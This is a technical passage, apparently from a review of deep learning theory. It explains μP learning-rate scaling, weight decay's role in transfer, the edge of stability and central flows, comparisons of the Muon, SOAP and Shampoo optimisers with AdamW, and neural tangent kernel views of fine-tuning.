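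Lazy networks are much easier to analyse, using the neural tangent kernel, but they keep the features they started with. The choice of scaling also matters in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. Multiplying the output by 30 instead left the weights almost unchanged, though the loss still fell.

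### Why the learning rate should fall as 1/n

A unit in a hidden layer receives values $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from the layer before, each of typical size 1, and computes $h = \sum_j w_j x_j$. The weights start out random, with typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum of $n$ terms is only about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as one term, and $h$ has a typical size of 1 at any width.

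The changes that training makes to the weights are not random in this way. The gradient for $w_j$ is $g x_j$, where $g$ is how fast the loss would rise if $h$ rose. Most LLM trainers use some version of the optimiser Adam, which divides each gradient by its own recent size, so that every weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ whether its gradient is large or small. In the simplest case, a single step on a single example, $w_j$ changes by $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g x_j)$, and therefore

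$$\Delta h = -\eta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{sign}(g x_j)\,x_j = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g) \sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_j| \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\; n\,\overline{|x|}$$

where $\overline{|x|}$ is the average size of the inputs. All $n$ terms now have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling. The effect of a step grows in proportion to the width, and to keep it constant the learning rate must fall as $1/n$.

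Suppose 0.01 is the best learning rate at width 256 and $\overline{|x|}$ is 1. One step then changes $h$ by about 2.56. At width 4,096, the same learning rate would change $h$ by about 41, far more than the typical size of $h$. Dividing the learning rate by 16, to 0.000625, brings the change back to about 2.56.

Lowering the learning rate of the whole network would cause a different problem. The first layer of an LLM turns each token into a list of $n$ numbers, its embedding. A wider model has longer lists, but each number in them still changes by about $\eta$ per step, so there is no growth to correct. With a learning rate 16 times lower, a wide model would barely learn its embeddings. μP therefore treats the layers differently:

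| Weights | Initial size, standard | Initial size, μP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (embeddings) | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| Hidden | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | constant | $1/n$ |
| Output | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/n$ | constant | $1/n$ |

The smaller output weights put the network in the rich regime. μP also changes a scaling factor in a transformer's attention layers, again because terms that start out unrelated become aligned in training. Yang and colleagues argue that μP is the only scheme of this type that lets every layer learn as fast as it can while keeping the network's internal values bounded.

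### The first tests

The cleanest test in *Tensor Programs V* used a translation model with 40 million parameters and a proxy a quarter as wide, with 4 million. With the compute needed to try 5 random settings on the full model, Yang and colleagues could try 64 on the proxy. They repeated each kind of search 25 times, and the median translation score was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The bigger difference was in reliability, as the 25th-percentile score was 35.27 with transfer and 33.62 with direct tuning. Copying settings without μP made training diverge.

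"Tensor Programs V" also describes training a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The small model used to tune its settings had a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. With those settings, the large model had a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings. Its performance over a range of tests was comparable to that of the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

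This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of μP, because the baseline mistakenly used a different form of attention. The μP model also ran into numerical problems, so the team trained it at higher precision than the baseline. Nobody searched for the best settings at full size, so the test doesn't measure how close the copied settings came to the best ones.

Some settings don't transfer, such as the amount of regularisation (measures against memorising the training data), because the best amount depends on how much data there is as well as on the size of the model. The small model also has to be wide enough and trained for long enough for transfer to work. For language models, the minimum was roughly a width of 256 and 5,000 training steps.

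The method also works in reverse, from a large model to a small one. When a 6-billion-parameter model in another project kept diverging during training, the team translated its settings to a 100-million-parameter model and reproduced the instability. They could then fix the problem by retuning the small model.

### Why a narrow proxy is wide enough

Yang and colleagues pointed out a puzzle in their results. The theory describes the limit of infinite width, and a network of width 256 is far from that limit, since its loss is clearly worse than that of a network of width 4,096. The best learning rate must therefore stabilize at a much smaller width than the loss does, and the theory did not explain why.

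Until recently nobody had even proved that the best learning rate settles down at all. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, did so for deep linear networks, which are chains of layers without the nonlinear steps that real networks have between them. After any fixed number of steps, the output of such a network is a polynomial in the learning rate. Under μP the coefficients of this polynomial approach constants as the width grows, and so does the learning rate that minimises the loss. Under the standard scheme the best learning rate goes to zero. For a single step on a single training example, Hayou's formula for the limit reduces to

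$$\eta_\infty = \frac{1}{K\,\overline{x^2}}$$

where $K$ is the number of trained layers and $\overline{x^2}$ is the average squared input. The width has dropped out. (This is for plain gradient descent, where μP keeps the hidden layers' learning rate constant because the gradients themselves shrink as $1/n$.) In experiments, Hayou also saw stable learning rates in nonlinear networks trained with Adam, but the proof doesn't cover them.

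Transfer is worthwhile only if the best learning rate settles quickly enough as width grows. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) compare a network of width $n$ with an infinitely wide one, where $a_n$ is the gap between their best losses and $b_n$ is the gap between their best learning rates. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so an error of $b_n$ raises the loss by about $b_n^2$. They prove that tuning a proxy beats tuning the large model directly, for the same total computation, exactly when $b_n^2$ shrinks faster than $a_n$. In one simple model, where the hidden layer stays random and the setting to tune is a regularisation penalty, $a_n$ falls as $1/n$ and the extra loss from transfer falls as $1/n^2$. Making the proxy ten times wider therefore divides the first by 10 and the second by 100.

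μP doesn't guarantee this. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network to tell whether a point in 64 dimensions lies inside a ball, a task that needs a great many units. The best learning rate kept drifting as the network widened, and the estimated rates gave transfer no advantage. On another artificial task, the best learning rate suddenly shifted at a width of 8,192, and no experiment on narrower networks would have revealed this.

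One study proposes an explanation for why a learning rate tuned on a narrow language model also works for wider ones. It split the reduction in loss at each training step into contributions from different directions in each weight matrix, then ranked these by size. In small LLaMA-style transformers trained with Adam, the top 60 directions produced most of the reduction, and almost the same amount at every width. The remaining directions accounted for nearly all the benefit of a wider network but were not very sensitive to the learning rate. The best learning rate therefore depends mostly on the part of training that is the same in narrow and wide networks. The learning rate tuned at width 128 was close to the best at every width up to 2,048, although the loss kept improving as width increased.

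The evidence is qualitative, because measuring the rates precisely in language models would take too much compute. The explanation also fits less well for Muon, a newer optimiser that spreads its updates over more directions. Only about the top 10 directions behaved the same at all widths with Muon, and the learning rate tuned at width 128 was noticeably worse for wide models than their own best rate. Even where transfer works on average, it can fail on hard cases. On the 5% of images that were hardest for a classifier, the best learning rate fell as the network got wider. A developer who cares mainly about difficult problems might therefore need a different learning rate from the one that minimises a small model's average loss.

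### Deeper networks and mixtures of experts

Hayou's formula has no width in it, but it does contain the number of layers, so μP alone doesn't make the best learning rate independent of depth. In a transformer, each block adds its result to a running total. With $K$ blocks, theorists scale these contributions down:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + K^{-p}\,F_k(h_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is the running total before block $k$, and $F_k$ is what the block computes. Setting $p = 1/2$ is enough to stop the total from blowing up at the start, when the contributions are random and partly cancel. Earlier theoretical work favoured this value and argued that true transfer across depth was impossible. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate stayed stable with $p = 1$ but not with $p = 1/2$. They call the version with $p = 1$ CompleteP.

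Their explanation is that with $p = 1/2$ the blocks become lazy as the network gets deeper. Suppose a block multiplies its input by two weights, $u$ and $v$. When training changes both, their product changes by

$$u\,\Delta v + v\,\Delta u + \Delta u\,\Delta v$$

The last term is the nonlinear part. For the whole network to learn at a steady rate, each weight must change by about $K^{p-1}$, so the last term is smaller than the others by this factor. The factor is 1 at any depth when $p = 1$, but $1/\sqrt{K}$ when $p = 1/2$. In a network of 100 blocks, $1/\sqrt{K}$ is 10%, so with $p = 1/2$ a deep network learns differently from the shallow one that the trainer tuned.

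In models with 1.5 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), CompleteP reached the same loss as μP with 11.8% less computation at the best shape, which had 32 layers, and 34.4% less at 179 layers. CompleteP also weakens an old rule of thumb that a transformer's width should be about 100 times its depth. The experiments behind that rule used settings that favored shallow models over deep ones. At 1.5 billion parameters, a width-to-depth ratio of only 12 was enough to come within 1% of the best loss under CompleteP, while μP needed a ratio of about 39.

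Many LLMs are now mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. A developer can scale up such a model by adding experts, enlarging them, or having each token use a smaller share of them. Simon and colleagues cite first studies from 2025 and 2026 that take these changes to their limits, but consider it unsettled how the limits interact. Dey and colleagues left mixtures of experts out of their work. A developer who scales one up therefore has less theory to rely on than one who only widens an ordinary transformer.

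### How much of the credit belongs to weight decay

The argument for the $1/n$ rule used a single training example, but a step of LLM training uses a large batch of text. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difference matters, in experiments with batches of about a million tokens. A step's effect on any one token comes partly from that token's own gradient, which lines up with the input as in the derivation, and partly from the other tokens' gradients, which mostly don't. When the batch is much larger than the width, the other tokens' gradients contribute most of the effect. This makes little difference early in training, because different tokens have similar gradients then, but the gradients diverge later.

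The team measured the percentage change in a layer's output caused by a 1% change in its weights. μP assumes that this ratio grows as $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the model's width. In LLaMA-style models, the ratio followed this scaling early in training but soon fell to about 1 at every width. After that, μP's correction is unnecessary, and keeping it makes wide models change too slowly.

Kosson and colleagues find that *weight decay* makes up for this. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction, $\eta\lambda$, at each step, where $\lambda$ is another hyperparameter. Eventually the shrinking balances the growth that the updates cause, and the size of an update relative to the weights settles at a level proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. In the standard version $\lambda$ stays the same, so these relative updates get smaller when μP lowers $\eta$. In the "independent" version $\lambda$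 rises as $\eta$ falls, which keeps $\eta\lambda$ constant. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.1 at width 256, it becomes 1.6 at width 4,096, and $\eta\lambda$ is 0.001 at both widths. The independent version thus gradually cancels μP's correction. In models with up to a billion parameters, the best learning rate still transferred well with independent weight decay and poorly with the standard kind.

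On this account, μP mainly makes wide models start slowly in a long training run. Practitioners already do something similar with warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first part of training. Kosson and colleagues replaced μP's scaling with a stronger warmup that rose exponentially. This sometimes gave good transfer too, but it needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Lengthening the usual linear warmup did not work.

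The derivation is still valid, but the finding shows it applies to a shorter part of training than its users had assumed. Yang and colleagues had noted that their reasoning assumes a width much larger than the number of training steps, which is never true of an LLM. They relied on experiments to show that the rules work anyway, and Kosson and colleagues still regard μP with independent weight decay as a sound method in practice.

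### Does the theory help anyone train an LLM?

Critics of deep learning theory tend to grant that hyperparameter scaling is its best practical result, but they raise two objections. The first, which is largely right, is that people could have found the rules by experiment or with toy models. The derivation above needs little more than adding up $n$ numbers, and Yang and colleagues explain the rule in much the same way. According to Kosson and colleagues, later researchers found that standard initial weights with a separate learning-rate rule for each type of layer work at least as well as full μP. For depth scaling, theory was misleading at first, and Dey and colleagues worked out their explanation after seeing strong experimental results.

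Still, a toy model that gives the right exponent is a useful theory. Without it, a trainer would have to find by experiment how the learning rate of each type of weight should change with width. Before μP, practitioners guessed large models' settings from small ones, with results that Yang and colleagues describe as hit-or-miss. The objection applies more to the elaborate mathematics of infinite-width limits, which is needed to prove the rules in general but not to use them.

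The second objection, engineers' claim that academic theory of this kind has been no use for LLMs, is too strong in the case of μP. Kosson and colleagues list several models whose developers reported using variants of it, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. The evidence for the largest commercial models is weaker. Meta used an internal method called MetaP for Llama 4, and configuration files suggest that xAI used μP for Grok-2. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*, which Jakub Pachocki co-wrote, but that doesn't prove OpenAI used the method.

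Developers adopted the rules, but that doesn't show how much they gained from them. Measuring the gain would require comparing μP with careful tuning by other means at the scale of a real LLM, and a company that can afford this experiment has little reason to publish the results. The engineers may also have been thinking of other parts of the theory, or have seen μP as a product of industry, since several of its authors worked at Microsoft and OpenAI.

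## The edge of stability and the design of optimisers

μP rescales the learning rate as a network gets wider, but it doesn't explain what limits the learning rate in the first place. The classical answer is the curvature of the loss. In a narrow valley with steep walls, a step that is too long lands on the opposite wall, higher up than where it started.

The simplest such valley is $L(x) = \frac{1}{2}Sx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $S$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The gradient is $Sx$, so one step of gradient descent gives

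$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta S x_t = (1 - \eta S)\,x_t$$

Suppose the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1. If the curvature is 15, each step multiplies the error by −0.5, so $x$ jumps to the other side of the valley but ends up half as far from the bottom. If the curvature is 25, each step multiplies the error by −1.5, and after ten steps it is 58 times as large. The boundary between shrinking and growing errors is at $S = 2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

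The curvature of a network's loss differs from one direction to another. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction and is called the *sharpness*. Near any given set of weights the loss is roughly quadratic, and gradient descent with step size $\eta$ diverges on a quadratic if the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$ in any direction. Classical theory therefore suggests that training works only while the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$.

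### Training past the threshold

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness of real networks doesn't stay safely below $2/\eta$. They used full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. As long as the sharpness was below this threshold, it kept rising, a tendency they call progressive sharpening. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

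With ordinary learning rates, the sharpness soon reaches the threshold. In a small network trained at $\eta = 0.01$, it climbed to the threshold of $2/\eta = 200$, and the weights then began to swing back and forth with growing amplitude, as the quadratic picture predicts. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling, with many small rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above $2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise towards the new, higher threshold.

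So the learning rate determines the curvature the network ends up with, which reverses the classical account, where the learning rate is set by the curvature. Taking tiny steps avoids the edge but is slow. In one comparison, it took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000. Simon and colleagues count the edge of stability and scaling laws among the field's simple empirical laws, which they compare with Boyle's and Hooke's laws.

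### How the oscillation corrects itself

Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee worked out in 2022 why training survives. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so it cannot show what happens when the curvature itself changes. The following valley can:

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,y\,x^2 - c\,y$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the valley floor and $y$ is the position along the valley. The valley gets narrower as $y$ increases, and on the floor $y$ is also the sharpness. The term $-cy$ makes the floor slope downhill towards the narrow end, which stands in for progressive sharpening. Gradient descent gives

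$$x \leftarrow (1-\eta y)\,x, \qquad y \leftarrow y + \eta\left(c - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\right)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, training goes through a cycle:

1. While $x$ is tiny, $y$ rises by 0.05 per step.
2. Once $y$ passes 20, $x$ changes sign at every step and grows.
3. When $x$ is more than 1 in either direction, $\frac{1}{2}x^2$ exceeds $c$ and $y$ starts to fall.
4. Once $y$ is below 20, the swings shrink, and $y$ can rise again.

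The correction depends on $x^2$, so it pushes in the same direction from either wall. In a real network the corresponding term is $\frac{1}{2}x^2\nabla S$, where $\nabla S$ is the gradient of the sharpness. This term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which the usual quadratic analysis leaves out.

### Central flows

Following every swing is hopeless in practice. Several directions usually reach the threshold together, and their oscillations interact, often chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore describe only the average path. The swings to either side cancel, so the average of $x$ is zero, but the average of $x^2$ is some positive number $\sigma^2$. When one direction is at the threshold, the averaged weights $w$ follow

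$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

The second term is a penalty on sharpness that nobody put into the training objective. To find its strength, they require the sharpness to stay at $2/\eta$, which leaves only one possible value:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle \nabla S,\,-\nabla L\rangle}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}$$

The numerator measures how strongly ordinary descent would raise the sharpness. In the example valley, $\sigma^2 = 2c = 1$, which is the size of swing at which $y$ stops moving. Without fitting any constants, the theory predicts the path of the weights, the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. This curve lies above the loss on the central path by $\sigma^2/\eta$ because the weights are mostly on the valley walls.

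Cohen and colleagues tested this on six architectures, including a transformer, using part of a standard image dataset and an artificial sorting task. The real weights generally stayed close to the predicted path and much farther from the path of plain gradient flow, which ignores the oscillations. The predicted loss curves and oscillation sizes also matched the real ones well. This is a demanding test because a prediction of the weights can fail in many more ways than a prediction of the loss.

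The match was worse at high learning rates, in networks with abrupt nonlinearities, and with cross-entropy, the loss that LLMs use. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training without momentum (a running average of past gradients). It also takes progressive sharpening as given, so why networks sharpen remains unexplained. Calculating the flow takes too much compute for anything but small networks.

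### Do language models train at the edge?

LLM training differs from these experiments in two ways. It uses mini-batches, so the loss surface changes slightly at every step, and *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out that the full-batch sharpness then need not settle near $2/\eta$. LLM trainers also mostly use AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Adam gives each weight its own step size, so the relevant sharpness is the one measured after rescaling the weights accordingly. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the full-batch threshold for this rescaled sharpness is

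$$\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

where $\beta_1$ sets how long the momentum lasts. At the common setting of 0.9 the threshold is $38/\eta$, which may help explain why Adam tolerates such a wide range of learning rates.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on language models in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of GPT-style models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at a range of learning rates. The model is at the edge if the lowest learning rate at which the simulation diverges is close to the one in use. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

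They first had to deal with another failure of the quadratic approximation. In some directions the loss curves downwards, and training on a quadratic diverges along those directions at any learning rate. After warmup, this negative curvature was at most a tenth of the largest positive curvature, but it was always present, so they added a term to cancel it.

Many, but not all, of the checkpoints were at the edge. In one set of runs, training was at the edge much of the time with batch sizes of 512 and 1,024, but with small enough batches it left the edge after the early phase. Models also left the edge when the learning rate decayed towards the end of training, and they did not return after a large enough drop. Very high learning rates took training well past the edge, and the final loss was worse.

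These results make it likely that much LLM pretraining happens at the edge of stability, since developers use large batches, although the largest model tested was tiny by current standards. The results don't extend the central flow to LLMs, because the simulation detects where the quadratic approximation breaks down but doesn't predict where the weights go next. Cohen and colleagues were unsure whether mini-batch training follows a smooth path like the central flow.

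### From explaining optimisers to designing them

Central flows have so far been more useful for understanding existing optimisers than for inventing new ones. Cohen and colleagues analysed a simplified version of RMSProp (Adam without momentum) that uses a single step size for all the weights. They showed that at the edge of stability this step size automatically settles at $2/S$, the largest stable value. This happens without the optimiser measuring the curvature, because the oscillations enlarge the gradients and larger gradients reduce the step size. When the team removed the sharpness penalty from the flow, progress was faster at first but slower later, because the weights drifted into sharper regions where only short steps are stable. They conclude that a good optimiser should steer towards flat regions as well as adapt to the local curvature.

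Shampoo, SOAP and Muon, the recent optimisers that have attracted the most attention, came from a different line of theory. Adam uses a separate step size for each weight, so it can't fit a narrow valley in the loss that runs diagonally, where two weights have to change together. These newer optimisers instead treat each layer's weights as a matrix and multiply the layer's gradient by other matrices.

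Muon is the simplest to describe. Any matrix is a sum of patterns, each linking one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output, and a pattern's singular value is its strength. In symbols, the gradient is $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. Muon sets them all to 1 and updates the weights by $-\eta\,UV^\top$. Take this gradient for a layer with four weights:

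$$G = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}, \qquad UV^\top \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.05 & 1.00\\ 1.00 & -0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values of $G$ are 1.95 and 0.05, so plain gradient descent would follow one pattern 38 times as strongly as the other. Adam's first step would change all four weights equally. That step has singular values of 2 and 0, so it leaves out the weaker pattern. Muon follows both patterns equally strongly.

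In practice, Muon applies this to a running average of gradients and approximates $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that AdamW still handles the embeddings, the output layer and all parameters that don't form a matrix.

Shampoo, from 2018, is the ancestor of the other two. It keeps running averages $L$ of $GG^\top$ and $R$ of $G^\top G$, and its original update is $-\eta\,L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}$. Without the averaging, $L$ is $U\Sigma^2U^\top$ and $R$ is $V\Sigma^2V^\top$, so

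$$L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4} = U\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,V^\top = UV^\top$$

which is Muon's step. SOAP uses the eigenvectors of $L$ and $R$ as a new set of axes and runs Adam along them, so it keeps an individual step size for each axis pair, based on past gradients.

A direct argument also supports $UV^\top$. Among all updates that stretch no input by more than a fixed factor, it lowers the loss fastest, as estimated from the gradient alone. That makes Muon's design fairly strongly theory-led, but experiment also played a large part, since its developers built it for contests to train a small GPT as quickly as possible.

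### How much faster is Muon?

According to early reports, Muon trained models twice as fast as AdamW, and the developers of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, used a variant of it. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many such comparisons had used a badly tuned AdamW. In a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

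They compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each optimiser separately, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They measured an alternative's speedup as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the alternative used. No speedup exceeded 1.4. The matrix-based optimisers were the fastest, with speedups of about 1.3 on models of up to 520 million parameters, but at 1.2 billion the speedups for Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1. At that size, Muon's average score on tests of ability was 66.98, compared with 67.15 for AdamW. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

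That forecast is uncertain because it extrapolates a curve, and the decline itself may come partly from tuning. The team took its settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models from a fitted formula, and the full search it reports as a check was for AdamW. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much tuning can matter. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, enough to hide the whole advantage. When Qiu, Chen and colleagues adapted μP's rules to each optimiser, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all stayed near 1.4 times the speed of AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but with the standard scaling the advantage quickly vanished.

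A later test, *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), varied the length of training. Muon's advantage was mostly between 1.4 and 1.7 and SOAP's between 1.3 and 1.7, and neither clearly declined in longer runs. Wen and colleagues had found that SOAP overtakes Muon when there is a lot of data per parameter.

Batch size also affects how optimisers compare. Muon ranked below two refined versions of Adam in the 2025 benchmark that describes its division of labour with AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to the benchmark's small batches, which held at most 100,000 tokens in its most thoroughly tuned experiments, compared with at least 400,000 in their own. Small batches produce noisy gradients, so methods that average out noise do better.

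The evidence supports a saving of perhaps 30% in training tokens for models of up to about a billion parameters, when the settings are right. Kimi K2 shows that Muon works at a far larger scale, but there was no matching AdamW run to show how much Muon saved.

### Why equal singular values should help

The derivation of Muon finds the best step under one particular limit on step size. Other limits lead to other optimisers, so the derivation doesn't explain Muon's success. Researchers have since offered several explanations, each based on a different measurement.

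*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) compares the two optimisers' updates from the same weights. Judged by the gradient alone, both updates should reduce the loss by similar amounts, but the loss curves upwards less along Muon's update, which offsets less of the reduction. An earlier explanation, based on the data, is that Muon learns common and rare associations more evenly because the few strongest patterns no longer dominate each step. Both explanations could be true. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) instead attributes Muon's advantage to the way it redistributes step size among the patterns, and reports that a suitably unequal distribution works better still. If so, setting every singular value to 1, as Muon does, is a good approximation to a better rule.

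Ablation experiments, which remove one component at a time, don't settle which components matter. In *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026), a small network learned an arithmetic task about as fast with only Muon's equalising step as with the full optimiser, so that step seems to be what matters there. It is not enough in language modelling, where *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?* (2025) finds that equalising the singular values and adapting the step size to how much each gradient varies over time each help separately. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that Muon equalised the singular values more tightly than SOAP in those experiments, but SOAP made more progress per step.

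Why adapting to this variation helps is an open question. The variation may be noise from the random choice of batches, in which case it makes sense to give the noisier gradients less weight. It may also reflect the size of the oscillations at the edge of stability. If so, part of the speed of SOAP and Adam would come from the mechanism that central flows describe.

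## Linearised networks: tracing outputs to training examples

When a model repeats a false claim, a developer wants to know which training examples it came from. A theory of simplified, *linearised* networks connects individual training examples to individual answers, whereas scaling laws, μP and central flows describe training only as a whole. This theory poorly describes how LLMs learn from scratch, but researchers have built useful tools on it.

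### How one training step affects other examples

Linearising a function means replacing its curve with a tangent line. Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and outputs $\theta^2$. At $\theta = 3$ the output is 9 and rises six times as fast as the weight, so the linear approximation is $9 + 6(\theta - 3)$. If the weight moves to 3.1, the approximation gives 9.6 and the true output is 9.61, but if it moves to 6, the approximation gives 27 and the true output is 36.

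For a network with many weights, the same approximation is

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

where $f(x;\theta)$ is the network's output on the input $x$, such as its score for one possible answer, and $\theta_0$ holds the starting weights. The gradient here is that of the output, not the loss. The approximation is linear in the weights, though it can still be a complicated function of $x$.

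Now take one step of gradient descent on the example $x$. Let $e$ be the error, meaning the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. (For the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$, it is simply the output minus the target.) By the chain rule the weights change by $-\eta\,e\,\nabla f(x)$, so the output on a different example $x'$ changes by

$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\,K(x',x)\,e, \qquad K(x',x) = \nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

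$K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the products. It is large when both outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when they depend on no weights in common.

Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient of its output is $(1, 1)$ on $x$ and $(2, 0)$ on $x'$, so $K = 2$. The learning rate is 0.1 and the output on $x$ is too high by 0.5. A training step on $x$ lowers each weight by 0.05, so the output on $x'$ falls by $0.1 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, even though the network has never trained on $x'$.

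For a single small step this rule holds in any smooth network. In a linearised network the gradients never change, so $K$ doesn't either, and the effects of all the steps simply add up:

$$f_{\text{final}}(x') - f_{\text{start}}(x') = -\eta\sum_t K(x',x_t)\,e_t$$

With squared loss and small steps, training ends at the solution of kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, with one term for each example.

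### Pretraining breaks the approximation, but fine-tuning may not

The kernel stays fixed in an infinitely wide network that trains in the lazy regime. LLM pretraining is very different, because the model starts from random weights and has to develop its features. Simon and colleagues note that theories based on linearised networks often predict that far more data is needed than real networks require. These theories also can't explain the edge of stability. With squared loss, the loss of a linearised network is exactly quadratic, so its sharpness can't rise during training or fall back.

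Fine-tuning starts from features that are already useful, so the weights may need to move only a little. Simon and colleagues compare lazy training to elastic deformation, in which a small force stretches a material without rearranging its atoms.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They used RoBERTa-base, a model with over 100 million parameters that fills in missing words. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with kernel regression, using the pretrained model's NTK, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. Kernel regression reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the tasks. With 16 examples per class, it classified the sentiment of film reviews with 88.3% accuracy, against 89.0% for fine-tuning. Its accuracy was much lower on sorting questions by type,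 one of the two tasks where it fell short, at 56.0% against 80.3%.

Two methods can reach similar accuracy in different ways, so good accuracy doesn't prove that fine-tuning works as the kernel describes. The team therefore also checked whether the linearised network recovered at least half of fine-tuning's improvement, and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same. Eight tasks consistently passed every check. The thresholds were set by hand, and the kernel threshold was loose, allowing entries to change on average by up to twice their size. Fine-tuning on these eight tasks can fairly be called near-linear, but not linear.

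The wording of the task mattered a great deal. Malladi and colleagues usually followed a review with a phrase such as "It was" and had the model fill in "great" or "terrible". This turns the task into predicting a missing word, which the model was already trained to do in pretraining. When they trained a new classifier on top of the model instead, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points. The prompt for question types was just a colon, which probably gave the model too little information. They also prove a version of the link between prompts and the kernel's success. If a pretrained network would solve the prompted task perfectly in the limit of infinite width, its errors shrink as it gets wider, and fine-tuning then needs only a small, linear adjustment.

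The kernel view also suggests why LoRA works. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. At the start of training, this is equivalent to randomly projecting the gradients. Random projections nearly preserve the overlaps between vectors if they keep enough dimensions, so the kernel is almost the same as for full fine-tuning. This explanation covers only tasks where the kernel describes fine-tuning. All the evidence comes from classification with a few dozen examples per class, which is very different from turning an LLM into an assistant.

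### Why preference training can make good answers less likely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, get closer to that case by assuming less. They don't need the kernel to stay fixed, only the *relative* influence of one example on others to remain fairly stable. They write the change in the model's log-probabilities after one step as

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x') \approx -\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x)$$

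This is the one-step rule for a model that outputs probabilities over many tokens. $G$ is the error, the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. $K$ is now a matrix with an entry for every pair of tokens, and $A$ converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability.

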